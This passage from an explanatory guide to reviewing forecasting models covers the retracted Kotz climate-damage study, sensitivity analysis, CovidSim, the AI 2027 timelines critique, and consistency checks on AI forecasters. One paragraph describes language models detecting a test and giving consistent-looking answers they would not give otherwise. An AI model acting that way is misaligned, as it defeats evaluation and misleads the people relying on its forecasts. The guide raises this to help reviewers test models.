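### Regions that move together

A week after the first critique, *Nature* published a second by Christof Schötz of the Technical University of Munich and PIK itself. He argued that Kotz and colleagues had treated regions as more independent than they are. Neighbouring regions share weather, and regions in the same country share recessions, so a thousand regional records hold much less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

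If 1,000 regions fall into 50 groups, and all the regions in a group move identically, the data contain only 50 independent observations. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so the true error is √20, or about 4.5, times what a calculation with 1,000 would give. Real regions don't move identically, but Schötz concluded that after a proper correction the study's results were no longer statistically significant, meaning the data could not rule out that the measured effect was due to chance.

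### The revision and the retraction

The authors broadly accepted both critiques and posted a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek figures, removed growth rates that straddled two data sources, and added a term to control for economic trends unrelated to climate. They also allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The ranges below come from PIK, and the dollar figures and cost comparison from PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025):

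| By mid-century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Income loss, central estimate | 19% | 17% |
| Income loss, likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Damage a year | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

The authors say their main findings hold. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved the problem, because regions far apart can still belong to the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations faded with distance. Rerunning the analysis with regions grouped by country or trading bloc, whatever the distance, would help show who is right.

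A bigger puzzle is why the central estimate is still 17% when leaving out Uzbekistan had cut it to 6%. Correcting a country's data is different from deleting them, but the revision also changed the method. It reports that, with the new method, the estimate stays within the main uncertainty range when Uzbekistan is left out. That is reassuring about Uzbekistan, but it suggests that the answer depends heavily on the choice of statistical controls. A reviewer should ask for a run with the corrected data and the original method, then for runs that add the other changes one at a time.

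*Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They and the institute took full responsibility for the oversight in PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) and said they would submit a new version for peer review.

### What the NGFS told its users

On 22 August 2025 the NGFS posted a notice that the paper had received critiques and that the authors had revised it "with limited impacts on results". That assessment was the authors' own, and the revision had not yet been peer-reviewed. The notice included neither the 6% nor the 23%, so a bank that read only the notice would have had little reason to worry.

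In November the NGFS (2025) issued a more useful cover note, listing exactly which outputs relied on the Kotz estimate. These included every result labelled "physical" or "combined" from its main economic model. Most of the results on the costs of moving away from fossil fuels did not rely on the estimate, and neither did the separate short-term scenarios. A bank that had used only the standard carbon prices could therefore keep its analysis, while one that had used the 2050 output losses had to reconsider it.

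On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account when applying Phase V. It left the scenarios available, repeated that they are not forecasts, and promised an updated method in its next set of long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. It also announced an independent scientific advisory committee.

Phase V stayed in use in the meantime. In February 2026 a European Central Bank expert presented it to banks as the current long-term set, in the slides of Global Credit Data's *NGFS Scenarios In Action* (2026). The slides list several gaps in the scenarios, such as tipping points and poor coverage of developing countries, but not the retraction. The NGFS (2026) avoided the problem in a later study of droughts, floods and other extreme weather by taking the size of its shocks from Phase IV.

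The NGFS's *From Principles to Practice* (July 2026) sets out the network's plans, which include a better assessment of physical risk in Phase VI and stronger governance of its scenario work. The network's list of publications up to 19 October 2026 contains no new long-term scenarios.

PIK is also working on Phase VI, with money from the Climate Works Foundation, according to PIK's *NGFS VI*. Its scientists contributed model data to Phase V, and Wenz co-authored the damage function in Phase IV. None of this is improper, and one of the two critiques came from a PIK researcher. But a provenance record should show that one institute appears at several points in the chain, so that the new committee knows where an outside check would help most.

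### Should the NGFS have withdrawn the figures?

The case for withdrawal is that the damage figures relied on a paper whose authors no longer stood by its numbers. Critics also thought the process was too slow. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, says *Nature* learned of fatal flaws in the paper more than 18 months before the retraction. If so, the journal knew about them months before the NGFS released Phase V.

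Correcting the Uzbekistan data does not answer a further objection. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* summarises a critique by Hopper, published by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks. Hopper argues that Kotz and colleagues probably exaggerated the damage by adding up delayed effects over many years without letting them fade. The NGFS attributed most of the increase in Phase V to these delayed effects.

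Returning to Phase IV, however, would have meant using a function that left out rainfall and that the NGFS thought likely to understate the losses. There is other evidence of large damage. The EDHEC Climate Institute made its own projections from different data, without the Uzbekistan problem, and found losses of the same order of magnitude. Hsiang, who helped to expose the error, also co-wrote a well-known 2015 study that found large losses. Even without Uzbekistan, the original method gives a loss of 23% by 2100.

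Some researchers think economic models understate the damage from climate change. The University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker consulted 68 climate scientists for a report, which Common Dreams covered in *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis*. The report's lead author said current models miss cascading failures and thresholds.

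This evidence supports the claim that climate change will be expensive, but it gives much less support to the particular numbers in Phase V. Estimates of 6% and 17% can both count as large, but a bank that sets money aside against the loss needs to know which is closer to the truth. By November the NGFS had a list of the affected outputs, so it could have suspended only those.

### One paper, many institutions

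By January 2026 the NGFS had 152 members. Its guide for users, updated in November 2025, describes how central banks from Mexico to Japan, the International Monetary Fund, and private firms such as McKinsey and Bloomberg have used its scenarios. Central Asia Climate Portal's *Global climate study found faulty due to distorted data on Uzbekistan* says that the World Bank and the US government also used the study's forecasts. An error in five years of Uzbek income data could therefore have affected many decisions.

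It is unclear how many stress tests used the Kotz estimate. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists tests by regulators in Britain, Canada, Singapore, Hong Kong and elsewhere, all of which used earlier phases that did not contain the estimate. Regulators take a year or more to adopt a new phase, and that delay seems to have partly protected them by accident.

In a chain this long, everyone can also easily assume that somebody else has checked. The journal had sent the paper to reviewers, and the NGFS relied on the paper because a leading journal had published it. Banks relied on the NGFS, which disclaims liability for any use of its scenarios and tells banks to build their own risk frameworks. The Daily Herald quotes Hsiang as saying that "everybody who works with data has some responsibility to look at the data".

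Shared sources also make agreement look like confirmation. If ten central banks report heavy losses and all ten used Phase V, they are relying on a single estimate of climate damage. The city could make the same mistake if it paid a second consultancy for a bed forecast and that firm also took its 20% from the five-outbreak report. The second forecast would give the council no further evidence for the 20%.

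The council should therefore ask any second forecaster for its list of sources before paying for the forecast. It should also keep its own list after the vote and note which decisions relied on each source. If the five-outbreak report is corrected, the council will know whether the correction affects its bed order, and may still have time to change the order.

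## Testing how the results respond to changes

The reviewer has traced the city's inputs as far as the records go, but the share infected and the share in hospital at the peak are still doubtful. The reviewer can find out how much these doubts matter by changing the inputs and running the model again. This works even if the model owner keeps the program secret, as long as someone runs it on values the reviewer chooses and returns the results.

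Most of this work is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of the output. The leave-one-out test that exposed the Uzbek data is closely related.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to vary one input across its range while holding the others fixed. *Elementary Effects Analysis of factors controlling COVID-19 infections in computational simulation* (2020) first does this with four inputs to a simulated epidemic. Its score for each input is the highest peak in infections minus the lowest, divided by the highest. If infections peak at 1,000 when nobody wears a mask and at 400 when everyone does, the score for masks is 0.6.

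Changing one input at a time can miss the outcome that a decision-maker fears. The city's low scenario, for example, needs 400 beds. If either the share of people infected or the share of infected people who are hospitalised turns out 40% higher, the city needs 560. A reviewer who tested these changes separately would report that the city's 600 beds are enough. But if both shares turn out 40% higher, the city needs 784. The two inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

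The problem gets worse as models gain inputs. The possible values of two inputs can be drawn as a square. A one-at-a-time test starts in the middle and moves only along two lines, so it stays within the largest circle that fits inside the square. That circle covers 79% of the square. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills about a quarter of 1% of the equivalent cube, and the test includes no points outside that sphere.

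The elementary-effects method, which *Elementary Effects Analysis* also uses, improves on one-at-a-time testing by repeating the steps from many different starting points. If the same increase in the share hospitalised adds 100 beds from one starting point and 400 from another, that input interacts with something. With four inputs and ten starting points, the method takes only 50 runs.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

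A fuller method varies all the inputs at once and then works out how much of the resulting spread each one caused. It measures spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Call the output *Y* and one of the inputs *Xᵢ*. The analyst fixes *Xᵢ* at some value, runs the model many times while the other inputs vary, and averages the results. Repeating this for many values of *Xᵢ* gives a set of averages. If they differ a lot, *Xᵢ* matters a lot. The variance share of *Xᵢ*, also known as its first-order Sobol index, is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance:

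*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*)

The variance share leaves out interactions. The total-effect index includes them. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except *Xᵢ*:

*Tᵢ* = 1 − Var(E[*Y* | all inputs except *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*)

An input with a large variance share is worth measuring better, because learning its value would narrow the forecast. The reviewer can disregard an input whose total effect is near zero, at least within the range tested.

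If the inputs are independent and the variance shares add up to 1, there are no interactions. In *How to restart?* (2020), a simulation of infections inside a public building, the shares added up to 0.94, so interactions accounted for only 6% of the variance. The number of people in the building at the start mattered most, followed by the type of mask. How far people moved during breaks hardly mattered, so a building manager who used this model could reasonably leave movement during breaks unrestricted.

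### The city's chance of running out of beds

The council's reviewer asks doctors and the model owner how wrong each input might be, and settles on a standard deviation for its logarithm: 0.5 for the share infected, 0.3 for the share hospitalised and 0.2 for the share in hospital at the peak. This means the true values could easily be higher or lower than the best guesses by factors of 1.65, 1.35 and 1.22 respectively.

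Logarithms help because they turn the model's multiplication into addition, and the variances of independent quantities then add. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the share infected accounts for 0.25/0.38, or 66%, of it. The number of beds itself is still a product of the inputs, so some of its variance comes from interactions between them.

| Input | Variance share, log of demand | Variance share, beds | Total effect, beds |
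|---|---|---|---|
| Share infected | 66% | 61% | 70% |
| Share of those hospitalised | 24% | 20% | 27% |
| Share of patients in hospital at the peak | 11% | 9% | 12% |

The first column adds up to 101% because of rounding. The second adds up to about 91%, and the missing 9% comes from interactions between inputs. The third exceeds 100% because it counts each interaction once for every input involved. If the council has money for one more study before the vote, that study should be on the share infected.

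The council can use the same figures to calculate the probability it has lacked since the start, that demand will pass 600 beds. The calculation assumes that the three inputs are independent, that the errors in their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that the central scenario of 800 beds is the median. The standard deviation of log demand is √0.38, or 0.616. On the log scale, 600 beds is ln(800/600) = 0.288 below the median, or 0.47 standard deviations. The probability of passing 600 beds is therefore 0.68. By the same method, the probability of passing 1,000 beds is 0.36.

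On these assumptions, more than a third of possible waves would be worse than the owner's "high" scenario. The middle 90% of outcomes runs from about 290 to 2,200 beds. The owner's range of 400 to 1,000 is much narrower because the owner varied only the share infected, and not by much.

The probability of 0.68 is well above the break-even probability of 0.4, so buying is the better choice on these figures. The 0.68 depends on the reviewer's three standard deviations, which are judgements, but doubling all three would lower it only to 0.59, which would not change the decision. As long as the median stays above 600 beds, the probability stays above one half, however uncertain the inputs are.

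The decision is more sensitive to a mistake in the best guesses. If the reviewer discards the fifth outbreak, the median falls to 600 beds and the probability falls to 0.5. The share in hospital at the peak contributed only 11% of the variance, yet changing it lowered the probability by 18 percentage points. The variance share depends on how uncertain the reviewer assumed each input to be, so the reviewer cannot use it to detect a confident guess that is wrong.

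### Inputs that move together

The calculation also assumed that the inputs are independent, which may be false. A more aggressive strain might spread faster and put more people in hospital. If the logarithms of those two shares have a correlation of 0.5, the probability of passing 600 beds falls slightly to 0.65, and the probability of passing 1,000 rises to 0.38. Alternatively, a severe disease might frighten people into staying at home, so that the two shares move in opposite directions. With a correlation of −0.5, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.32. The council would buy the beds with either correlation.

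Correlation between inputs makes the variance shares harder to interpret, because some of the variance comes from two inputs jointly. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) divides this joint variance using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. The analyst adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes. The paper applies this method to a model of the first French COVID-19 outbreak. It also cites Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, who in 2020 called sensitivity analysis essential for models meant to predict the effects of public policy. Saltelli has also promoted a wider checklist, sensitivity auditing, which covers the framing of the problem as well as the numbers.

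### CovidSim

Few models have faced harsher public scrutiny than CovidSim, the epidemic code from Imperial College London. Researchers there adapted it from an older model for planning against pandemic influenza. It simulates individuals who meet at home, school, university and work. In March 2020 its results helped move the British government from accepting the spread of the virus to suppressing it.

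Programmers criticised the code when a version became public that spring. Neil Ferguson, who led the work, had already described it as thousands of lines of undocumented code written more than 13 years earlier. Critics found that it could give different results when run twice with the same settings, and some concluded that the government should have ignored the model. The fault was real, but it mattered less than it sounds because CovidSim uses random numbers to decide who infects whom. Its results vary between runs anyway, so users need to average several.

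In June 2020 Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge reran the public version of the code and reproduced the main findings of Imperial's March report, with small differences. A team from research institutes in Amsterdam, London and Poznań used the original code and reproduced the report's figures exactly, but only on Microsoft's cloud service; their attempt on a Linux machine failed.

Reproduction established that Imperial had reported what its program produced. It could not establish how far the results depended on doubtful inputs, and this was the main subject of the same team's study, published in 2021. CovidSim has 940 input parameters. Many of them, such as the vaccination settings, played no part in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial modellers, the team tried out 60 and narrowed these to the 19 that affected the results most. They then ran the model 3,000 times on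 a supercomputer for each of two policy scenarios. (When so many runs would cost too much, analysts can use a surrogate model, a simpler and faster imitation of the original, as Palar and colleagues describe.)

Three of the 19 parameters accounted for about half of the variance in total deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other:

- how long people carry the virus before they become infectious;
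- how far social distancing reduces contact;
- how quickly case isolation begins.

The team also compared the spread of the outputs with the spread of the inputs. On average, an input's standard deviation was about 20% of its mean. For predicted deaths, it was 61% of the mean in the scenario with stricter controls and 39% in the other, so the model roughly tripled the relative uncertainty in the first scenario and doubled it in the second. In the study's summary, the team describes this as magnification "by up to 300%", which readers could easily mistake for a fourfold increase.

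Some amplification is normal when uncertain quantities combine. The city's one-line formula has an average input uncertainty of 0.33 on the log scale and an output uncertainty of 0.62, nearly double, and it is too simple for bad programming to be the cause. So the tripling is weak evidence against the code, but it is a good reason not to plan around a single run. In the stricter scenario, Imperial's report had given 8,700 deaths. The average over the team's runs was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. In the other scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while runs with other reasonable inputs reached the same number in under 200 days, so a hospital planner who saw only the standard run would have expected far more time.

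Even these wide ranges did not cover the deaths Britain recorded. The epidemic had probably started earlier than the model assumed. The team had also held fixed the reproduction number, which is how many people each infected person infects when nobody is immune, because they treated it as part of the scenario. A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs that are varied, so theirs could not show how much this number mattered. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) tested four parameters in a COVID-19 simulation, and the reproduction number had the largest effect on the peak, with a score of 5.57 against 2.35 for the next.

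In fairness, Imperial's report mainly argued that doing nothing would be disastrous and that one measure alone would not be enough; it did not claim to predict the death count for the coming months. Its argument could still hold if the estimated number of deaths were off by a factor of two or three, but such an estimate would be too inaccurate for ordering intensive-care beds.

### Changing the equations

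A model's equations are assumptions too, and a reviewer can ask the owner to swap one for a plausible alternative. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* reports three such swaps:

| Change to the model | Peak infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| People mix through social networks instead of evenly | +14.9% | +8,855 |
| Immunity fades over 180 days instead of lasting | +22.3% | +15,240 |
| Most cases are severe instead of mild | +8.1% | +31,100 |

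The ranking depends on the output. Severity had the smallest effect on the peak and the largest effect on deaths. A reviewer who tested only the number of infections would have told the city to worry about immunity, although severity probably matters more for hospital beds. This is another reason to write down the decision and its key output before running any tests.

Past data often can't show which version of a model is right. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) varied four uncertain features of the virus and found several combinations that all gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions. The same combinations gave very different estimates of how many people had been infected and how many were immune, which a minister would have needed to know to decide when to lift restrictions. Koenen and colleagues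 say the differences they measured are a lower bound, because real models have far more than four uncertain parameters.

### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The story drew on a model that forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply.

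The simpler version of the model extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters started from a time horizon of 15 minutes, at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to growth in which every doubling takes equally long and "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

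A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out the consequences in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If each doubling takes 10% less time, the doubling times form a series with a finite sum:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The infinitely many doublings all finish within 45 months. The first ten take about 29 months, the next ten about 10, and all the rest together less than six. The time horizon therefore passes any threshold for a superhuman coder and reaches infinity before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value.

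A Reddit user tested how much the forecast depended on the starting horizon by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which sets the AI back by about 36 doublings. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because other runs used slower kinds of growth. The starting value therefore had some influence on the forecast as a whole, but almost none on the part that produced the early dates. Anyone could have run this test without understanding the model, by entering an absurd input and checking whether the answer became absurd too.

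The 10% figure, by contrast, has a large effect on the forecast. At 5% the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and at 20% after less than 23. The forecasters had run thousands of simulations with varying inputs, but they had kept both the 10% and the 15 minutes fixed, so their wide spread of dates included no uncertainty about one of the inputs that mattered most. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had begun to vary the 10% figure in an update by the time the critique appeared.

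titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves built on different but arguable readings of the data put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. titotal endorsed none of them, and concluded that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support from theory or data.

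In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and acknowledged a bug in how the model sped up AI research. They also paid titotal $500. Fixing that bug moved the median date by about nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

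They kept the superexponential curve, and now think they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that only faster-than-exponential growth can get there with finite resources. They also think planning and noticing mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, so an AI that has learned to manage a one-year project has learned most of what it needs for a two-year one. titotal doubts both points, because even a very capable AI need not succeed at tasks of unlimited length, and AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

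The first argument supports very rapid growth eventually, but the date depends on when the acceleration starts and whether the figure is 5% or 20%, and the argument establishes neither. The forecasters have a stronger argument when they say that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model with judgement is better than judgement alone. A company that would take precautions at a 10% chance by the end of 2027 would have acted on both the original forecast and the corrected one, but a company with a 40% threshold would have changed its decision.

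In December 2025 the forecasters replaced the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed less help from AI in the meantime. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) then presented a much simpler version. It plotted the median date against each parameter while the others varied over their ranges, which avoids the weakness of tests that change one parameter and hold the rest fixed. The two parameters that delayed the date most were how quickly software improvements run into diminishing returns and how slowly automation follows from greater computing power. METR found the bigger model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications", which suggests that they did not depend much on its extra detail. The forecasters have since moved their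 dates earlier twice, in early 2026 and in the autumn, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

### A six-week delay worth two or three days

The AI Futures Project's new model also lets users compare policies. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial". The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

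The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Amodei compared six weeks with one AI company's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months. Amodei also wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and six weeks is useful for that however little it postpones later models. Lifland estimated the effect on when dangerous AI arrives, and Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

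An estimate like this is the difference between two runs of the model, one with the delay and one without, so some errors cancel out. If every date in the model is a year too early, the difference may still be about right. But an error in how research depends on pretraining would not cancel, because it affects only the run with the delay. If all progress had to wait for the new model, dangerous capabilities would arrive at least six weeks later. The first question for the forecasters is therefore what share of progress they assume can continue without the new model, and how much the estimate of two to three days changes if that share is different.

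Outsiders have already rerun the model for another policy. Amodei had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that in the AI Futures Project's model a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay an AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and a 14-day wait by about 4 weeks. The milestones differ slightly, but the results are similar. This is evidence that outsiders can operate the model and get results like its owners', but not that the model is right, because both sets of results come from the same equations.

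### Checking an AI forecaster for contradictions

A language model that gives probabilities has no list of parameters for a reviewer to vary. The reviewer can vary the questions instead, and check whether the answers fit together. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that the city's wave arrives before January (call this A). It also gives 0.5 that, if the wave arrives by then, it will pass 600 beds (call this B). The probability of both must then be

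P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

If the forecaster answers 0.4, the council knows without waiting for the winter that at least one of its three answers is wrong. The check can't identify which one, because the 0.4 could be right and the 0.5 too low.

Other checks work the same way. The probabilities that the wave will and will not pass 600 beds must add up to 1. The probability of passing 1,000 beds can't be higher than the probability of passing 600. Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not affect the answer. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checks of this kind for AI systems whose answers people cannot easily verify, and found contradictions in the forecasts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

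Paleka and another group of colleagues later measured the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. If the forecaster above were willing to bet at its own odds, a trader could sell it a bet that pays £1 if A and B both happen, for 40p. The trader could then buy a bet that pays 50p if A happens, for 30p, and bet 50p at even odds on B, with the stake refunded if A doesn't happen. The trader makes 10p whatever happens. The group found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, so these checks are a helpful early sign of accuracy on questions that nobody can score for years.

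Small changes in how someone asks a question can also affect the answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested five AI models that return probabilities without any written reasoning, on tasks such as deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Asking two questions together instead of separately reversed between 11.7% and 22.4% of the smallest model's yes-or-no answers, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for a model five times larger. A reviewer needs to run this test on the exact model the council will use, because the result for a larger model from the same family would be falsely reassuring.

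Delaunay also examined the "confidence" that these models report with each answer. In one example, a model gave a patient with chest pain a 90% probability of needing immediate care and reported a confidence of 0.63. The confidence figure comes from a fixed formula and measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, not how often such answers are correct. A hospital that acted whenever confidence exceeded 0.6 would therefore be relying on a number that nobody had checked against real patients.

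An AI forecaster can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If it wrongly treated the new infection like ordinary influenza, it might put the chance of passing 600 beds at 0.05, the chance of staying at or below 600 at 0.95 and the chance of passing 1,000 at 0.01. These answers are consistent and would probably stay the same if the questions were reworded, but they would lead the council to refuse beds it needs. A simulation that leaves out a route of infection can also be wrong while giving steady results under every change to its inputs.

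Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and a series of questions about A, then B given A, then both together looks very much like one. If all three come in one conversation, the model can multiply its earlier answers and return a perfectly consistent 0.3, even though it would have given 0.4 to a council officer who asked only the last question. The reviewer should therefore put each question in a separate session, word it as a council officer would, and mix it with the city's ordinary requests.

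## Asking for an explanation and checking it

A doctor who read an AI forecaster's reasons might notice that it was treating the new infection like ordinary influenza, a mistake that consistency checks would miss. A council can ask the owner of any model for an explanation and will usually get one. The council then has to find out whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the output, or only sounds plausible.

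### What an explanation is for

Most reviewers want an explanation so that they can find errors. Once the city's doctors know that the estimate of 20% of patients in hospital on the busiest day comes from outbreaks of other diseases, they can say whether those diseases are similar enough to this one. An explanation can also help users notice when a forecast no longer holds. If a forecast depends on schools staying open, someone has to redo it on the day they close.

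People who lose out from a decision will want reasons too. If the city closes a clinic to pay for the beds, the clinic's patients will need an explanation short enough to follow and definite enough to dispute. A reviewer looking for errors needs much more detail, so the council should tell the model owner what the explanation is for.

### The forms an explanation can take

The simplest explanation is a written list of assumptions, with a reason for each and a note of what would make it wrong. For the city, one line might read: "20% of patients in hospital on the busiest day; average of five past outbreaks; too low if the wave is unusually fast." The list is easy to check, but it doesn't show which assumptions affected the result most.

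Another form states what would have to change for the output to be different. In the central scenario, the city needs 800 beds and has 600. Demand would fall to 600 if any one of these changed:

- the share infected fell from 20% to 15%;
- the share of those hospitalised fell from 2% to 1.5%;
- the share of patients in hospital at the peak fell from 20% to 15%.

A councillor can follow this list without knowing the formula, and can see which assumptions to question. Discarding the fifth outbreak would produce the last change listed. But a large model allows many such lists, and an owner who picks only far-fetched changes can make a result look more robust than it is. The council should ask for the smallest change that would bring demand down to 600, and for the smallest such change that its own experts think likely.

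An owner can also offer a surrogate model, which imitates the original. Palar and colleagues point out that the term has two meanings. In engineering, a surrogate is a fast imitation used to save computing time, and it may be as opaque as the original. In explainable AI, it is an imitation simple enough for people to understand. Both kinds add uncertainty because the imitation is never exact.

Readable surrogates often work only near one case. For example, a surrogate for the city's model, fitted around the central scenario, could start from 800 beds, add 40 for each extra percentage point of people infected, and add 40 for each extra tenth of a percentage point hospitalised. With 25% infected, it gives 1,000 beds, which matches the model. With 10% infected and 1% hospitalised, it gives no beds, while the model gives 200. A reviewer should therefore ask over what range the owner compared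 the surrogate with the original, and how large the worst error was.

LIME, a widely used method for explaining machine-learning models, builds a local surrogate of this kind. In the version Delaunay tested on models that take text as input, LIME removes words at random, records how the model's probability changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Versions closer to the original text count more in the fit.

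### Dividing up the gap between two scenarios

When two scenarios give very different results, a decision-maker will want to know which assumptions caused the gap. Suppose the share infected rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the share hospitalised from 0.02 to 0.03. Demand then rises from 400 beds to 1,200. How many of the extra 800 beds come from each change depends on which change the analyst makes first:

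| Order of changes | Beds credited to share infected | Beds credited to share hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Infected first (400 → 800 → 1,200) | 400 | 400 |
| Hospitalised first (400 → 600 → 1,200) | 600 | 200 |
| Average | 500 | 300 |

A Shapley breakdown uses the average over all possible orders, so it credits 500 beds to the share infected and 300 to the share hospitalised. For *n* changed inputs, the credit for input *i* is

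*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any set of changed inputs other than *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* have their new values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* change before *i* does. With two changed inputs, it is always one half.

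The credits always add up to the whole gap, but this requires a convention for dividing the effects of interactions between inputs. Changing one input alone would add 400 beds, and changing the other alone would add 200. The remaining 200 appear only when both change, and the rule splits them equally. Ten inputs can be changed in more than 3.6 million orders, but there are only 1,024 different combinations to run. When that is still too many, analysts estimate the credits from a sample of combinations, as in KernelSHAP, another method that Delaunay tested.

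A Shapley breakdown describes how the model got from one number to another. It is not evidence of causes in the world, and it is easy to misread even as a description of the model. In the model, a campaign that brought infections back down to 0.1 would save 600 beds, cutting demand from 1,200 to 600, but a councillor might conclude from the breakdown that it would save only 500. The credits also depend on the starting point. Compared with the central scenario of 800 beds, where a fifth of the city is already infected, the same 1,200 beds are an increase of 400, and all of it is credited to the share hospitalised.

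The two inputs may also have a common cause. If a new strain both spreads faster and makes people sicker, it is responsible for all 800 extra beds, but the model doesn't represent strains, so the explanation can't attribute the beds to one. Palar and colleagues list highly correlated inputs among the main difficulties in explaining simulations. In this case, the middle steps of the table describe waves that may be impossible, such as one with the new strain's spread and the old strain's severity.

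Finally, the credits would add up even if the model were wrong. If hospitals send patients home earlier when they are full and the model leaves this out, the council will get an exact breakdown of 800 beds it would never need.

### Whether explanations help people

Many experiments have compared the decisions people make with and without explanations. Among the best known are those in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, published by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in 2021. Across these experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features, such as size and number of bathrooms. Some participants could see how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its predictions.

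People who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong. In one test, the model overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's workings corrected this less than those who could not. The researchers suspected that reading the weights left people with less attention for the apartment. Pointing out the apartment's odd features helped.

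This result is awkward for anyone who wants explanations to help them find errors. However, the participants were members of the public who had a few minutes for each apartment. A reviewer with two weeks and a list of things to check may do better.

Later evidence is mixed too. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from experiments on people working with AI. About half came from conditions where people saw explanations, but these did not significantly improve decisions.

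An average can hide differences between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) shows this by re-analysing two earlier studies, one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and another in which they judged whether a product review was positive.

| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fake reviews: highlighting the words that mattered to the AI | +10 |
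| Fake reviews: showing two similar reviews | +8 |
| Fake reviews: highlighting random words | +7 |
| Positive or negative, book reviews: four kinds of explanation | 0 to +1 |
| Positive or negative, beer reviews: four kinds of explanation | −2 to 0 |

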